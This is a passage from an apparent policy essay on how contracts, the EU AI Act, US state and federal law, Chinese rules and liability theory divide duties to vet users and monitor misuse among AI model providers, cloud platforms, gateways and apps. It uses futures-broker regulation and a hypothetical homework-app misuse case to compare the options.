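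The futures cases offer only a few clues about firms' conduct. The best comes from Falcon Labs, which improved its checks on customers' locations after the CFTC sued an exchange over prime brokers' sub-accounts. Cleary Gottlieb takes that suit to be the one against Binance. Falcon Labs acted before Binance had paid anything, so a public accusation may be enough to change the behaviour of other firms that recognise their own conduct in it. But Falcon Labs is only one firm, and it had a second motive, because the CFTC often reduces penalties for firms that fix problems early. Prime brokers that read the same complaint and did nothing would appear in the record only if the CFTC caught them.

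Repeat offences could be read as a sign that penalties fail. The CFTC fined FCStone again in 2015, this time $140,000, under the same supervision rule. The firm had no adequate procedure for moving positions between customers' accounts, and noticed the problem only when a large margin call revealed that two accounts had different owners. An FCStone affiliate also paid the CFTC $200,000 that year for poor supervision of its swaps traders.

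The dates make this less damning. The gap in FCStone's procedures dated back to at least 2008 and lasted until May 2013, the month of the $1.5 million fine. It remained for more than a year after the smaller penalty of March 2012, so that penalty evidently did not prompt a thorough search for other weaknesses. The order can't show whether the larger fine did.

Interactive Brokers shows even more clearly why counting repeat orders can mislead. In September 2021 the CFTC penalised the firm again for poor supervision, this time because its trading system couldn't handle negative oil prices. ThinkAdvisor's *Interactive Brokers Fined $1.75M for Failures Amid Oil Futures Price Collapse* (2021) reports that the order also required $82.57 million in restitution, which the firm had already paid to its customers. Oil prices had turned negative in April 2020, four months before the money-laundering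 penalty, so that first penalty could not have deterred the failure.

The size of the penalties gives some idea of whether they should deter violations. Binance had to give up its gains and pay the same amount again. If that were the only consequence, a firm that cared only about money would still profit on average from breaking the rules whenever its chance of getting caught was below one half. Falcon Labs gave up its fees and paid half as much again, which would deter the same firm only if it expected at least a two-in-three chance of getting caught. Real firms have more to lose. Binance also faced criminal charges, Zhao went to prison, and a registered broker can lose the registration its whole business depends on. The simple calculation may be closer to the truth for a small unregistered firm with little reputation and an office abroad.

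Good evidence of deterrence requires a measure of misconduct that doesn't depend on how hard the regulator is looking. Futures regulators could examine a random sample of introducing brokers every year with the same tests and publish the failure rate. If someone does this, the fall in enforcement since 2025 will be a useful test of deterrence. The CFTC's own cases may not show the result until about 2029, because of delays of four years between an offence and an order.

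Model providers face the same difficulty when they publish the number of accounts they have banned. An outside tester could buy access from 50 randomly chosen gateways every three months, send each the same series of suspicious requests, and record how many stopped the account and how quickly. If the share that stopped it rose among gateways selling OpenAI's models after OpenAI removed a careless one, but not among gateways selling only other companies' models, that would be reasonable evidence that the removal had changed how the remaining gateways behaved.

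## What AI law and contracts demand of each layer

OpenAI can remove a careless gateway because the gateway agreed to OpenAI's terms. Firms currently divide responsibility for AI misuse mainly through contracts like this. European and American laws impose very few duties on the firms between a model provider and its users, while China's rules impose more.

### What an app promises its provider

If the homework app buys access directly from OpenAI, OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement makes the app responsible for everything that happens under its account, including what the student does. The agreement also lets OpenAI suspend a customer that allows its users to break OpenAI's policies.

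The app must also indemnify OpenAI, which means covering OpenAI's costs if an outsider brings any claim related to the app, even if the app followed every rule. In return, OpenAI indemnifies the app only against claims about intellectual property, such as copyright. If victims of the student's password stealer sued both companies, the app would have to cover OpenAI's legal costs and any damages OpenAI had to pay, while OpenAI would owe the app nothing under its indemnity.

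In most other disputes between the two companies, neither can recover more than the app paid OpenAI in the previous 12 months. An app that spends $300 a month could recover at most $3,600. The limit does not apply to the indemnity, so the same app could owe OpenAI millions. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, which tracks changes to the agreement, shows that the January 2026 edition kept the 12-month limit. That edition also makes customers solely responsible for ensuring their use complies with sanctions and export controls.

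Anthropic's direct terms are similar. The version ConductAtlas recorded in May 2026 requires customers to cover claims related to their users' inputs or to use that breaks Anthropic's policies. The student's request would probably fall into both categories.

Buying through an authorised reseller changes little. Carahsoft, which sells software to US government agencies, publishes versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms that still make the customer responsible for its account. xAI, which develops the Grok models, states that it has no direct contract with its customers' end users.

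### What a cloud platform adds

Anthropic is legally the seller of Claude on Amazon Bedrock, even though AWS runs the model and bills the customer. According to AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, a customer who uses Claude there accepts Anthropic's terms. In the student's case, OpenRouter therefore has contracts with both Anthropic and AWS.

Under the August 2025 version of those terms, OpenRouter must cooperate with Anthropic's reasonable requests for information, including requests to verify OpenRouter's identity and how it uses Claude. It can't resell Claude unless Anthropic expressly approves. Anthropic can suspend OpenRouter if one of OpenRouter's users breaks the usage policy.

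These terms give Anthropic considerable power over a customer whose prompts it never sees. Anthropic could ask OpenRouter how it handles requests for malware, but it would first need a reason to. AWS's service terms let AWS give a model provider information about a customer's use, but not the customer's content. AWS could presumably tell Anthropic, for example, that OpenRouter's traffic had tripled overnight.

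Under its terms, AWS "may" use automated abuse detection. Customers agree to let AWS look for misuse, but AWS does not promise to look for it or find it. AWS also makes the account holder responsible for end users' inputs and outputs, and repeats this in its abuse-detection guide. In its *Service Specific Terms* (2025), since replaced by a newer version, Anthropic disclaimed responsibility for the cloud platforms.

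OpenRouter's indemnity to Anthropic does not apply to the extent that a claim arises from Anthropic's own wilful misconduct or violation of law. If a law required Anthropic to monitor for malware and Anthropic failed to do so, it might have to bear the resulting losses. New legal duties could therefore change who pays even if the contracts stay the same.

### What a victim gets from these contracts

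The person whose passwords the student stole didn't sign any of these contracts and generally can't enforce them. An indemnity moves money between companies only after someone has a claim against one of them.

Suppose a court orders Anthropic to pay the student's victims $2 million. Anthropic could demand the money from OpenRouter, and OpenRouter could try to recover it from the homework app. If the app has $10,000 in the bank, OpenRouter loses about $1.99 million. The victims still get their money because the court found Anthropic liable and Anthropic can pay. If the court had found only the app liable, they would have $10,000 to share.

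AI contracts push the cost of violations down towards the firm least able to pay, whereas a futures guarantee makes the large broker pay for the small broker's violations.

A reasonable argument for this is that the indemnity gives the app an incentive to watch its users. But a company with $10,000 can't lose much more than $10,000, so the prospect of owing millions adds little to the risk it already faces of going out of business.

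The contracts do not take away the victims' right to sue, and the limits on liability do not bind people who never agreed to them. But the victims can use that right only if a law makes at least one of the companies liable to them.

### Model providers under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is the broadest AI law in Europe or the United States. It covers companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU, wherever they are based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Its latest amendments came into force in July 2026 (Official Journal of the European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026).

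Article 53 of the EU AI Act sets the basic duties of general-purpose model providers. They must keep technical documentation, give companies that build on their models the information they need, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of their training data. None of these duties requires a provider to know who uses its model or what they ask it.

Article 55 also requires providers of models with "systemic risk" to evaluate those models, assess and mitigate their systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a measure of total computation.

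Article 55 does not mention identity checks or reading prompts, but a provider would struggle to mitigate the risk of someone building a biological weapon with its model if it never looked at how people used it. The EU's code of practice, which providers can sign to help show that they comply, lists examples of mitigations, including limiting API access to vetted users and monitoring inputs and outputs. These are only examples, so a provider could choose other measures if they reduced the risk enough.

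In practice, Article 55 probably leads large providers to monitor for the most serious misuse. It is much less likely to require them to catch the student, since one password stealer is a crime but hardly a systemic risk. The duty falls on Anthropic even when AWS holds the prompts. Article 55 doesn't require AWS, as the host, to help, so Anthropic has to secure that help by contract.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to fine model providers since August 2026. The maximum is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

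### When a downstream firm becomes a provider

A company that modifies someone else's model can take on a model provider's duties. According to Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), the Commission's main test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the original took 6 × 10^25 operations, the modification would have to use more than 2 × 10^25. A homework app that spent a few hundred dollars on fine-tuning would use far less than that.

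A firm that modifies a model enough to take on a provider's duties becomes responsible only for its own modification. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* gives the example of adding details of new training data to the original provider's documentation.

When a modification falls below the threshold, the Act doesn't clearly assign responsibility for it. Orrick infers that the original provider remains responsible, with a possible exception if the modifier releases the model under its own name. Because the Act doesn't require modifiers to tell the original provider what they changed, Orrick recommends contracts with reporting duties and audit rights. A provider that wanted to learn about misuse in an app would need much the same clauses.

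The European Commission's *Article 25* sets a different test for who counts as the provider of a "high-risk" AI system, such as one that grades students or screens job applicants. A firm becomes the provider if it puts its own name on such a system, substantially modifies one, or changes another system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. A school that set up a general chatbot to mark final exams could therefore become a provider.

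A provider of a high-risk system must consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse" in its risk management and monitor how the system performs after release. But lawmakers probably weren't thinking of misuse such as asking an exam-marking system for malware.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act covers deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk system in their work. A school that bought an exam-marking system would have to follow its instructions, have competent staff oversee it, and watch for problems. It would normally have to keep any system logs it controls for at least six months and report serious incidents. These duties protect the students whose exams the system marks. A student who uses a homework app at home is not a deployer, because the definition excludes personal use.

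The July amendment also postponed the high-risk rules. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reports that they now apply from fixed dates in late 2027 or 2028. In June 2026, the Commission's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on how companies in a supply chain should divide the work.

### A gateway and a plain wrapper under the Act

Under the EU AI Act, a European gateway that sells unmodified access to Claude and GPT models is not their provider, because it did not develop them and does not sell them under its own name. It may not be a distributor either. The definition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 25* covers firms that make an AI system available, and a model offered through an API with no application around it is arguably not a system. Even if it were a system, the Act's main duties for distributors concern high-risk systems.

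The gateway could therefore have 40,000 users and no duty under the Act to identify or monitor any of them. If it added a chat page, it would probably become the provider of an AI system, but this would not give it a general duty to look for malware requests.

The homework app puts an unmodified model into a product, much like the customer-facing chatbot in one of CMS's scenarios. The app's owner is the provider of an AI system but not of the model inside it. Since August 2026, Article 50 has required such providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) explain the rule. The app has to tell the student that it is an AI, but it does not have to identify the student or detect the request for a password stealer.

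The amendment also affects who supervises the app. According to CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026), the AI Office alone supervises systems whose maker also developed the underlying model. OpenAI would deal with the AI Office about both ChatGPT and the model behind it. A homework app built on the same model would normally answer to a national authority. If the student's request led to an investigation, the national authority might have the app's records while the AI Office had OpenAI's.

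The Act is much stricter about a few kinds of application. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the amendment added new prohibited categories, including "nudification" apps. The ban applies to a small company selling such an app even if the app uses another company's model. Enforcement still depends on authorities finding the app, because the ban does not require the gateway serving the app to check what its customers are building.

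### California and New York

The main American state laws on frontier AI apply to the companies that train the models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that use more than 10^26 operations to train a model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days.

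SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to describe how the developer mitigates catastrophic risks, but it does not require identity checks or misuse monitoring. A developer that promised to monitor accounts but didn't could face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The law can therefore make a voluntary promise binding, but a company can limit what is enforceable by promising less.

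The definition of catastrophic risk excludes most of the misuse that passes through gateways, because it requires a single incident to cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. It includes expert-level help with biological and other mass-casualty weapons, but it covers cyberattacks only when a model acts without meaningful human oversight. A very destructive attack might therefore fall outside the definition if a criminal directed each step.

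An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who rented enough capacity to train a major model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, and SB 53 left this requirement out.

Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes to New York's RAISE Act that brought it close to SB 53. The act takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. It adds no duties for gateways or ordinary apps.

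California's SB 243 directly regulates one kind of app, the companion chatbot, which is designed to meet a person's social needs. Its operator must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and users harmed by a violation can sue. But the law protects the app's own users, and the homework app probably isn't a companion chatbot.

### Federal bills and export controls

The closest thing to a federal rule on vetting AI users was an emergency order on 12 June 2026, in which the Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. According to Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), Anthropic could not verify nationality at scale, so the order amounted to a worldwide shutdown.

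The Commerce Department used its power over exports. According to Lawfare, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country. The department can also impose a licence requirement on a company immediately by letter, without the usual public consultation.

It is uncertain whether this power covers a hosted model. An essay in the Harvard Law Review points out that the letter named the models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, rather than particular answers. A user of a hosted model receives its answers but never the model. Commerce may have been concerned about answers that users might get in future, but it had previously said that potential access alone was not a release of technology.

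Commerce soon relaxed the order, letting a list of trusted partners, including their foreign employees, use Mythos 5 without a licence from late June (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain*). A list of approved organisations is much easier to check than the nationality of every user.

The episode shows the risk of putting a vetting duty only on the company at the top of the chain. None of the four companies handling the student's request would normally ask about the student's nationality. If the top company must exclude a group that no company further down can identify, its only safe way to comply is to exclude everyone.

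In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a narrower measure, the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department control foreigners' remote use of export-controlled items, such as advanced chips in a data centre. The bill would apply most clearly to rented chips. It might also cover someone who buys only a model's answers, depending on whether the model itself was under export control.

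Broader AI bills focus on large developers. According to ConductAtlas, the proposed Great American AI Act would not directly regulate most AI startups, though it would affect the companies they depend on. Another bill, H.R. 8094, would have the Federal Trade Commission oversee disclosures about AI models. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal for identity checks on cloud customers is not in force.

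Two federal rules do apply further down the chain. Sanctions law bars American companies from dealing with people on the Treasury's lists, and a company can face a civil penalty even if it didn't know whom it was serving. This is a reason to check names, though the law doesn't prescribe how. Online services must also report apparent child sexual abuse material when they learn of it. The statute expressly does not require them to search for it, so a gateway that doesn't inspect its traffic may never have anything to report.

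### Legal tools against resellers

Feldman argued in November 2026 that the US government already has the tools to act against resellers who sell American models in China. Those resellers send their customers' requests through accounts registered abroad, which makes it harder for US authorities to identify or reach them.

The legal case is strongest against resellers who use stolen API keys or credit cards. This is a crime under ordinary fraud and computer-crime laws, and Microsoft's suit over Storm-2139 relied partly on the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The case is weaker against a reseller who opens an account in their own name, pays the full price and breaks only the ban on resale. The Supreme Court read the Act narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* in 2021, so breaking a company's terms is probably not enough for a conviction under it. The provider could still close the account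 or sue for breach of contract.

Other proposals target the laboratories that buy the access. An article in Just Security recommends adding companies that distil American models to the Entity List, which restricts exports to them, and creating new sanctions under the president's emergency economic powers. The export restrictions might not cover a model's answers, because of the same uncertainty about whether those answers are exports. Sanctions would be broader, because OpenAI, AWS and even the homework app would have to refuse a sanctioned laboratory.

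Sanctions only work if the customer can be recognised, though. According to the Atlantic Council, Anthropic has accused Alibaba of using about 25,000 fraudulent accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude. Sanctioning Alibaba would not reveal which accounts were Alibaba's. The Atlantic Council draws a comparison with spyware, which dozens of countries agreed in 2013 to add to a common export-control list. Some countries never joined, and a reseller could likewise operate from a country that does not enforce American rules.

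### Suing the supplier

The best-known American ruling on an upstream AI supplier is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company behind the Character.AI chatbot app after her 14-year-old son died by suicide in 2024. She also sued Google, where the app's founders had worked on similar technology.

In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims continue, including two types of claims against Google. One treats Google as a component maker, which can be liable if it substantially participates in integrating its component into the finished product and that integration makes the product defective. The other alleges that Google knew about the danger and still substantially helped Character Technologies.

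The judge decided only that the claims were plausible enough to continue. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether Google was liable. Garcia also alleged that Google contributed staff, technology and computing power, a much closer relationship than OpenAI has with the homework app, which buys the same access as everyone else. The case concerned harm to a user of the app, whereas the student's victims never used the homework app.

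In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California ruled in 2024 that Workday, whose software helps employers screen job applicants, could be directly liable for discrimination as the employers' agent. The court's reason was that the employers had allegedly handed part of the hiring decision to the software. OpenAI is unlikely to be the student's agent in that sense, since the student delegated no legal duty to it. A case in which an app let a model decide which tenants to reject might be closer to Workday's.

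Outside AI, the Supreme Court has been reluctant to hold suppliers responsible for their customers' crimes. In *Smith & Wesson Brands v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), it threw out Mexico's suit against American gun makers. Mexico argued that the makers kept supplying dealers even though they knew some dealers sold guns illegally. The Court held that this general knowledge, combined with a failure to impose stricter controls, did not amount to aiding the illegal sales. OpenAI could make a similar argument about its gateways, but the argument would be weaker if OpenAI knowingly kept supplying a particular gateway that served criminals. The decision concerned aiding a crime, so it does not settle whether a provider could be liable for carelessness.

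Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI can't escape liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The company can still argue that it did not cause the harm or could not have foreseen it. In the student's case, OpenAI would probably argue that the student caused the harm.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive may make it easier for victims to get compensation. It treats software as a product, and the maker of a defective component can be liable along with the maker of the finished product. Victims don't need a contract with either company and don't have to prove carelessness. Member states must apply the directive to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

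The directive would still do little for someone whose passwords the student stole. It covers injury, damaged property and destroyed or corrupted personal data, but not money stolen from a bank account. The victim would also have to show that the model was defective, and a model isn't necessarily defective just because a determined person can misuse it. The Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims about AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

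### China's rules for every public service

China puts the same basic duties on every company that offers generative AI to the public. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, count companies that offer a service through an API as providers. A Chinese gateway and a Chinese homework app could therefore both be providers, even if neither had trained a model.

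If a provider discovers that someone is using its service for illegal activity, it must warn the user, restrict functions or end the service. It must also keep records and report the matter to the authorities. The homework app would have these duties for the student and could not leave them to the company that made the model.

China also requires identity checks in many cases. Rules on synthetic content that took effect in January 2023 require services to verify users' real identities, for example through a mobile phone number, and prohibit them from letting unverified users publish through the service. Chinese phone numbers are tied to real names, so a small app can rely on the phone company's check without collecting passports.

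Regulators also know about many of the apps. A developer that offers the public a service that could influence opinion must file its model with the authorities. An app that uses an already filed model can register locally through a simpler process, and must display which model it uses. This system is closer to the National Futures Association's public register than anything in American AI law is.

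China's system has serious drawbacks. Its rules on illegal content cover political speech, and real-name checks make it dangerous to ask a chatbot about forbidden subjects. The system also has not stopped unregistered resellers from openly advertising Claude on Taobao.

### The gaps by layer

The table lists duties to vet users or monitor misuse, and the duties closest to them. US sanctions apply to American firms in every row.

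| Layer | Usual contract terms | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | May monitor and suspend customers | Must mitigate systemic risks, which probably requires some monitoring. Gap: no express duty to vet users | Largest developers must follow their own safety frameworks. Gap: no general duty to vet or monitor | Must act on illegal use it discovers, and often verify identity |
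| Cloud platform | May monitor. Gap: no promise to do so | Gap: no clear duty when hosting another company's model | Gap: the proposed identity rule is not in force | Same duties if it offers the service to the public |
| Gateway | Responsible for its customers' use | Gap: no clear duty if it sells unmodified models | Gap: no general duty to vet or monitor | Same duties if it offers the service to the public |
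| Application wrapper | Responsible for its users, and must often cover claims against the model provider | Must disclose that it is an AI. Gap: no general duty to vet or monitor unless high-risk | Companion chatbots need a suicide-prevention procedure. Gap: no general duty for other apps | Same duties, plus registration in many cases |
| Compensation for outside victims | Gap: no promise to pay them | Strict liability for some injuries and damage. Gap: stolen money | Gap: courts have not settled when an upstream supplier must pay | Ordinary civil claims. Gap: no guarantee from the model provider |

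## Choosing who should bear each duty

European and American law leaves most of these duties unassigned. If a legislature filled the gaps by giving every duty to every firm, firms would repeat much of each other's work, and many small apps would close. Lawyers and economists who study accidents have a theory for choosing which firm should bear a duty, and it applies fairly well to AI misuse.

### Whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply

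The legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed making the "cheapest cost avoider" liable for an accident, meaning whoever could prevent the harm at the lowest cost, whether or not they were at fault. He wanted the law to reduce the cost of accidents as well as compensate victims. According to *The Costs of Accidents*, a reassessment of his work, economists before the 1960s thought the only question was how best to compensate victims.

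Pardolesi and Tassone's *Guido Calabresi on Torts* lists three costs that Calabresi wanted to keep down: the harm itself plus the effort of preventing it, the cost of spreading losses, and the cost of running the system. For AI misuse, reducing these costs may mean assigning duties to different firms. The homework app can probably stop the student most cheaply, because it can close one account. OpenAI can spread a loss over millions of customers, and a regulator would find it cheapest to supervise a handful of model providers.

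A simple example shows when one check is enough. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance each year that someone will misuse a model through an app. The model provider can run a check for $30,000, and the app can run one for $10,000. Each check halves the remaining risk. The total expected cost is the cost of the checks plus the remaining chance of misuse multiplied by the harm.

| Who checks | Total cost if the harm is 1,000 | Total cost if the harm is 10,000 |
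|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 | 1,000 |
| Provider | 80 | 530 |
| App | 60 | 510 |
| Both | 65 | 290 |

For a harm of 1,000, the app's check alone is cheapest, because once the app has cut the risk to 5 percent, the provider would spend 30 to prevent only 25 of expected harm. For a harm of 10,000, the provider's check would prevent 250 of expected harm, so both firms should check. The provider's check becomes worthwhile once the harm exceeds 1,200.

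This assumes the two checks work independently. The second check would add nothing, however large the harm, if both firms used the same classifier and missed the same requests. If each check caught exactly the misuse that the other missed, the two together would stop all the misuse at a combined cost of 40, and both would be worthwhile even for a harm of 1,000. An identity check and a classifier are more likely to complement each other than two classifiers are.

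Which firm can perform a duty at lower cost also depends on the duty. The app can close a user's account more easily, but a classifier that spots malware requests is far cheaper for the provider, which can build it once and use it for every customer. Looking for one firm that is cheapest at everything therefore makes little sense.

It also matters whether the law names the responsible firm before or after harm occurs. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa show in *Least-Cost Avoidance* that Calabresi's least-cost-avoider rule can fail when either of two parties could prevent an accident but neither knows the other's costs. Neither can then predict which of them a court will hold liable. An app might skip its check because it assumes OpenAI's classifiers are cheaper, while OpenAI relies on the app to know its users. A rule that names the responsible firm in advance avoids this problem, even if it occasionally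 names the firm with higher costs.

### When the cheapest firm can't pay

Suppose the law makes the app liable for the whole harm of 1,000, but the app has assets of only 100. The app will take too little care, because a firm can't lose more than it has and so treats any liability above its assets as if it equalled them (Shavell 1986, *The Judgment Proof Problem*).

Without the check, the app expects to lose 10 percent of 100, or 10. With the check, it would spend 10 and still expect to lose 5, for a total of 15. It therefore skips the check, even though checking would reduce the total cost to everyone from 100 to 60. The check would save the app money only if it had more than 200 to lose.

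A negligence rule would help somewhat, because the app would be liable only if it skipped the check. Checking would cost 10 and remove all liability, so an app with slightly more than 100 would check. Shavell finds the same general pattern. But if an app did the check and it failed, the victims would get nothing from the app.

The app has little reason to buy insurance voluntarily. Full cover would cost it at least 50 a year, and nine-tenths of that would pay for losses beyond the app's assets, which it would not have to bear if it were uninsured.

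Compulsory insurance can change the app's decision if the insurer can see whether the app checks. An insurer that charged only enough to cover its expected payouts would charge 100 to an app that doesn't check and 50 to one that does, so the app would spend 10 on checking to save 50. If the insurer can't tell which apps check, it charges them all the same premium, and a fully insured app has no financial reason to check. Compulsory insurance may then be worse than a minimum asset requirement, according to *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005).

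An asset requirement of just over 200 would leave only apps that have a reason to check. It would also shut out the app with assets of 100, even if its product were worth far more than the harm it might cause. Requiring full insurance could shut out the same app, because cover for a harm of 10,000 would cost 500 even if the app checked, five times what it owns. Shavell concludes that the best requirement may cover less than the full harm. Insurance for the first 1,000 of harm would cost this app 50 if it checked and 100 if it didn't, which would give it a good reason to check without driving it out of business.

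Under a provider guarantee, modelled on the guarantee agreements of futures law, the provider would have to pay whatever the app can't, which is 900 of the 1,000. This would leave the app's own calculation unchanged but give the provider a reason to intervene. If nobody checks, the provider expects to lose 90. Its own check would cost 30 and cut the expected loss to 45, for a total of 75. If it instead makes the app's check a condition of access, it expects to lose 45 and spends nothing. Even if it paid the 10 for the app's check, its total would be only 55. For a harm of 10,000, the provider would require the app's check and also run its own.

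With the guarantee, the provider therefore chooses the cheapest arrangement in both cases, as long as it can tell whether the app checks. If it can't, it will probably rely on its own check, which raises the total cost for a harm of 1,000 from 60 to 80.

Shavell also mentions criminal penalties, because the threat of prison can deter someone who has no money to lose. Such penalties would suit the sellers of Xanthorox better than the two people who carelessly run a homework app.

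### Making one firm police another

In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) studies liability for private parties who could disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with it. Accountants and lawyers are examples, since a fraudulent company may need both to sell its shares. OpenAI, AWS and OpenRouter are gatekeepers in this sense, because each can refuse customers access to a model.

Gatekeeper liability can hurt honest customers. Hamdani (2003), in *Gatekeeper Liability*, points out that gatekeepers will raise their prices to cover it, which may drive away only the law-abiding. Suppose a gateway has 1,000 customers, ten of whom will each cause $10,000 of harm. If it can't tell which ten, it would have to add $100 to every bill to cover the harm. That might drive away someone who wants help with essays, but not someone who expects to steal $10,000. Hamdani also expects liability to make gatekeepers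 monitor their clients, which would solve the problem if the gateway could find the ten. The case for gatekeeper liability is therefore much stronger where the gatekeeper can tell customers apart, for example by using safety identifiers.

Liability can also discourage a firm from monitoring for misuse. *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability* (Kraakman, 1998), a survey of research on liability for other people's wrongs, describes Jennifer Arlen's finding that a firm may monitor too little if what it finds makes it more likely to be liable. For example, if a gateway keeps no logs, victims have little evidence that the misuse passed through it.

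One solution in Kraakman's survey is to combine a separate duty to monitor with some liability that applies regardless of fault. The duty requires the firm to look for violations, and the liability gives it a reason to take other precautions too. Futures law roughly does this when a futures commission merchant (FCM) guarantees an introducing broker, since the FCM must both supervise the broker and pay for the broker's violations.

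Another problem is that gatekeepers depend financially on the clients they have to monitor, as Tuch notes in *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017). A gateway that earned a fifth of its revenue from one app would probably be slow to close that app's account.

### The provider alone or the intermediary alone

A legislature could give all the duties to the model provider, which would be the easiest arrangement to enforce. Williams and colleagues come fairly close to this position, although they consider only firms that modify a model. They would regulate upstream developers first because those developers have more resources and already do some of the work. Their list of possible duties includes vetting customers before letting them fine-tune a model, watching for prohibited modifications, and revoking access.

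In *The Revival of Respondeat Superior and Evolution of Gatekeeper Liability*, Van Loo (2020) disputes the common belief that large companies can escape liability by outsourcing. Banks rely on independent call centres and oil companies rely on drilling contractors, much as OpenAI relies on gateways to reach some of its customers.

The main difficulty is that a provider at the top of the chain usually doesn't know who the user is. Making the provider liable may only raise prices. In the economic model of *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), extending liability to the upstream provider changes neither investment in safety nor anyone's profits, because the provider passes the cost on through higher access fees. A real provider might do better by refusing careless apps or charging them more, but it would first have to identify them.

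Williams and colleagues add two other drawbacks of making the provider responsible for everything. The provider may forbid useful products or store everyone's conversations for long periods. A regulator with power only over providers couldn't act directly against a dangerous firm downstream.

Making the intermediary solely responsible would be closer to what AI contracts already do. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) offers a good principle for this: liability for a failure in one layer of an AI system should fall on whoever controls that layer. The homework app controls its sign-up page and its users' accounts, so it would be liable for failures there. It would not be liable for layers it can't control, such as the model's training, just because it owns the finished product.

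But a firm with control also needs the money and skill to use it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) notes that the firms deploying a model are often smaller and less technically capable than its developer, even though they adapt it for the settings where harm occurs. Sole responsibility would suit a bank that builds its own chatbot, since the bank has staff to run the checks and enough capital at risk for the threat of a lawsuit to matter. A two-person app company lacks both the staff and the capital, and a reseller complicit in misuse would ignore the duty.

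### Overlapping duties and tiers

Under overlapping duties, the provider and the intermediary would each have to check, and neither could use a contract with the other as an excuse. The economic reason, given in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), is that when several parties can each reduce a harm, any party without legal exposure will tend to invest too little in preventing it. The CFTC took a similar approach when it charged both FCStone and its introducing broker over the sugar trader.

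Overlapping duties work best when the firms need each other's information. Tuch (2010) argues in *Multiple Gatekeepers* that earlier writers wrongly treated each gatekeeper as able to stop fraud alone. In a large share sale, the lawyers, bankers and accountants each see only part of the business, so they can all miss a fraud. Tuch compares them to people who jointly cause an injury, and suggests rules that would compel them to cooperate. AWS and a gateway are in the same position when AWS has the text of a request and the gateway has the identity of the app that sent it.

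Requiring firms to give each other documents may not be enough. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that the EU AI Act relies too heavily on disclosure by providers when many companies share responsibility for one system. They also expect AI agents to widen the gaps between what model providers, system makers and deployers know. For example, if a user of the homework app starts asking for malware in June, a model description written in January won't contain that information.

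Two checks also cost more than one. In the earlier example, requiring both for a harm of 1,000 raises the total cost from 60 to 65, which may be tolerable. A worse possibility is that each firm checks less carefully because it expects the other to catch the problem. Suppose the app still spends 10, but its careless check stops only a fifth of misuse instead of half. The total cost is then 80, the same as if only the provider checked, so the app's spending brings no net benefit.

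Duties could instead depend on the type of intermediary and what the model can do. The example supports this, because one check was best for the smaller harm and two for the larger. A spelling app built on a weak model might have almost no duties, while a gateway selling a model that can help attack power stations would have many.

Williams and colleagues sketch a tiered system for firms that modify models. The rules would apply only if the original model was already regulated and the firm either had knowingly made a significant change to its safeguards or had other reason to think its changes created unacceptable risk. The firm would have to register, then show either that its changes did not raise the risk too far or that it had dealt with the danger. A version for firms that use a model as it is, like the homework app, could depend on whether the firm pools many users behind one account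 and whether the model has dangerous capabilities.

Under a tiered system, firms will try to qualify for the lowest tier. A gateway with 40,000 users could split into ten companies with 4,000 each, or call itself a chat app. Williams and colleagues recognise that a developer could similarly use a subsidiary to avoid restrictions. They suggest combining specific criteria, such as the amount of computing power, with a general one based on risk. The general criterion is harder to evade, but it leaves honest firms less certain about their duties.

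Regulators also won't know the size of a possible harm as precisely as the example assumes. They could easily misjudge a new model and put an app in the wrong tier. Such a mistake seems less dangerous if the lowest tier still includes a few basic duties that nobody can pass on, such as acting on a warning about a user. A tiered system with that minimum looks better than any of the other three divisions, because it doesn't make the developer of every small app pay for checks that matter only for dangerous models.

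### A cloud platform, a gateway and a two-person app

The futures model gives a reasonably complete answer for the student's chain, in which the homework app buys from a gateway and the gateway buys Claude from AWS. AWS and the gateway would both act as futures commission merchants, and the gateway would be fully responsible for its own customers. The app would act as an introducing broker with a guarantor, and Anthropic would set the conditions for access.

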